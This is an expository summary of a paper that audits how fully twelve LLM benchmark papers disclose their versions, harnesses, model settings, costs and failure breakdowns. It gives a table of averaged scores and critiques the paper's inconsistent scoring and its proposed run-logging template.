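Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, examined the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without tools. They began after failing to work out why two published scores for the same model on the same benchmark differed by about ten points. They scored each paper on five kinds of information, with 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial and 0 for none. These are the averages:

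| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Model settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Overall | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the eight agent papers reported the cost of running the models, and none fully specified its harness. The software environment was usually the underspecified part. Several papers referred to a package by a name that its owner can reuse for a different version, so a reader who follows the instructions a year later may get different software.

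The averages are rough because one person scored only twelve papers, and some of the scoring was inconsistent. For example, the AgentBench and SWE-bench papers both report the decoding method and number of attempts but omit the software that ran the open models, yet AgentBench received 1 for model settings and SWE-bench received 0.5. The scores also measure how much a paper discloses, so a careful experiment described briefly would score badly.

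Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest having the harness write this information to a file after every run, and provide patches of about 30 lines that do so for two existing agents. Their template records the system prompt, the tools, the step limit and the software environment, but it has no field for the tool-call parser, the chat template or the share of runs graded. Researchers could fill in every field and readers still couldn't tell that a mismatched parser had caused a score of zero.
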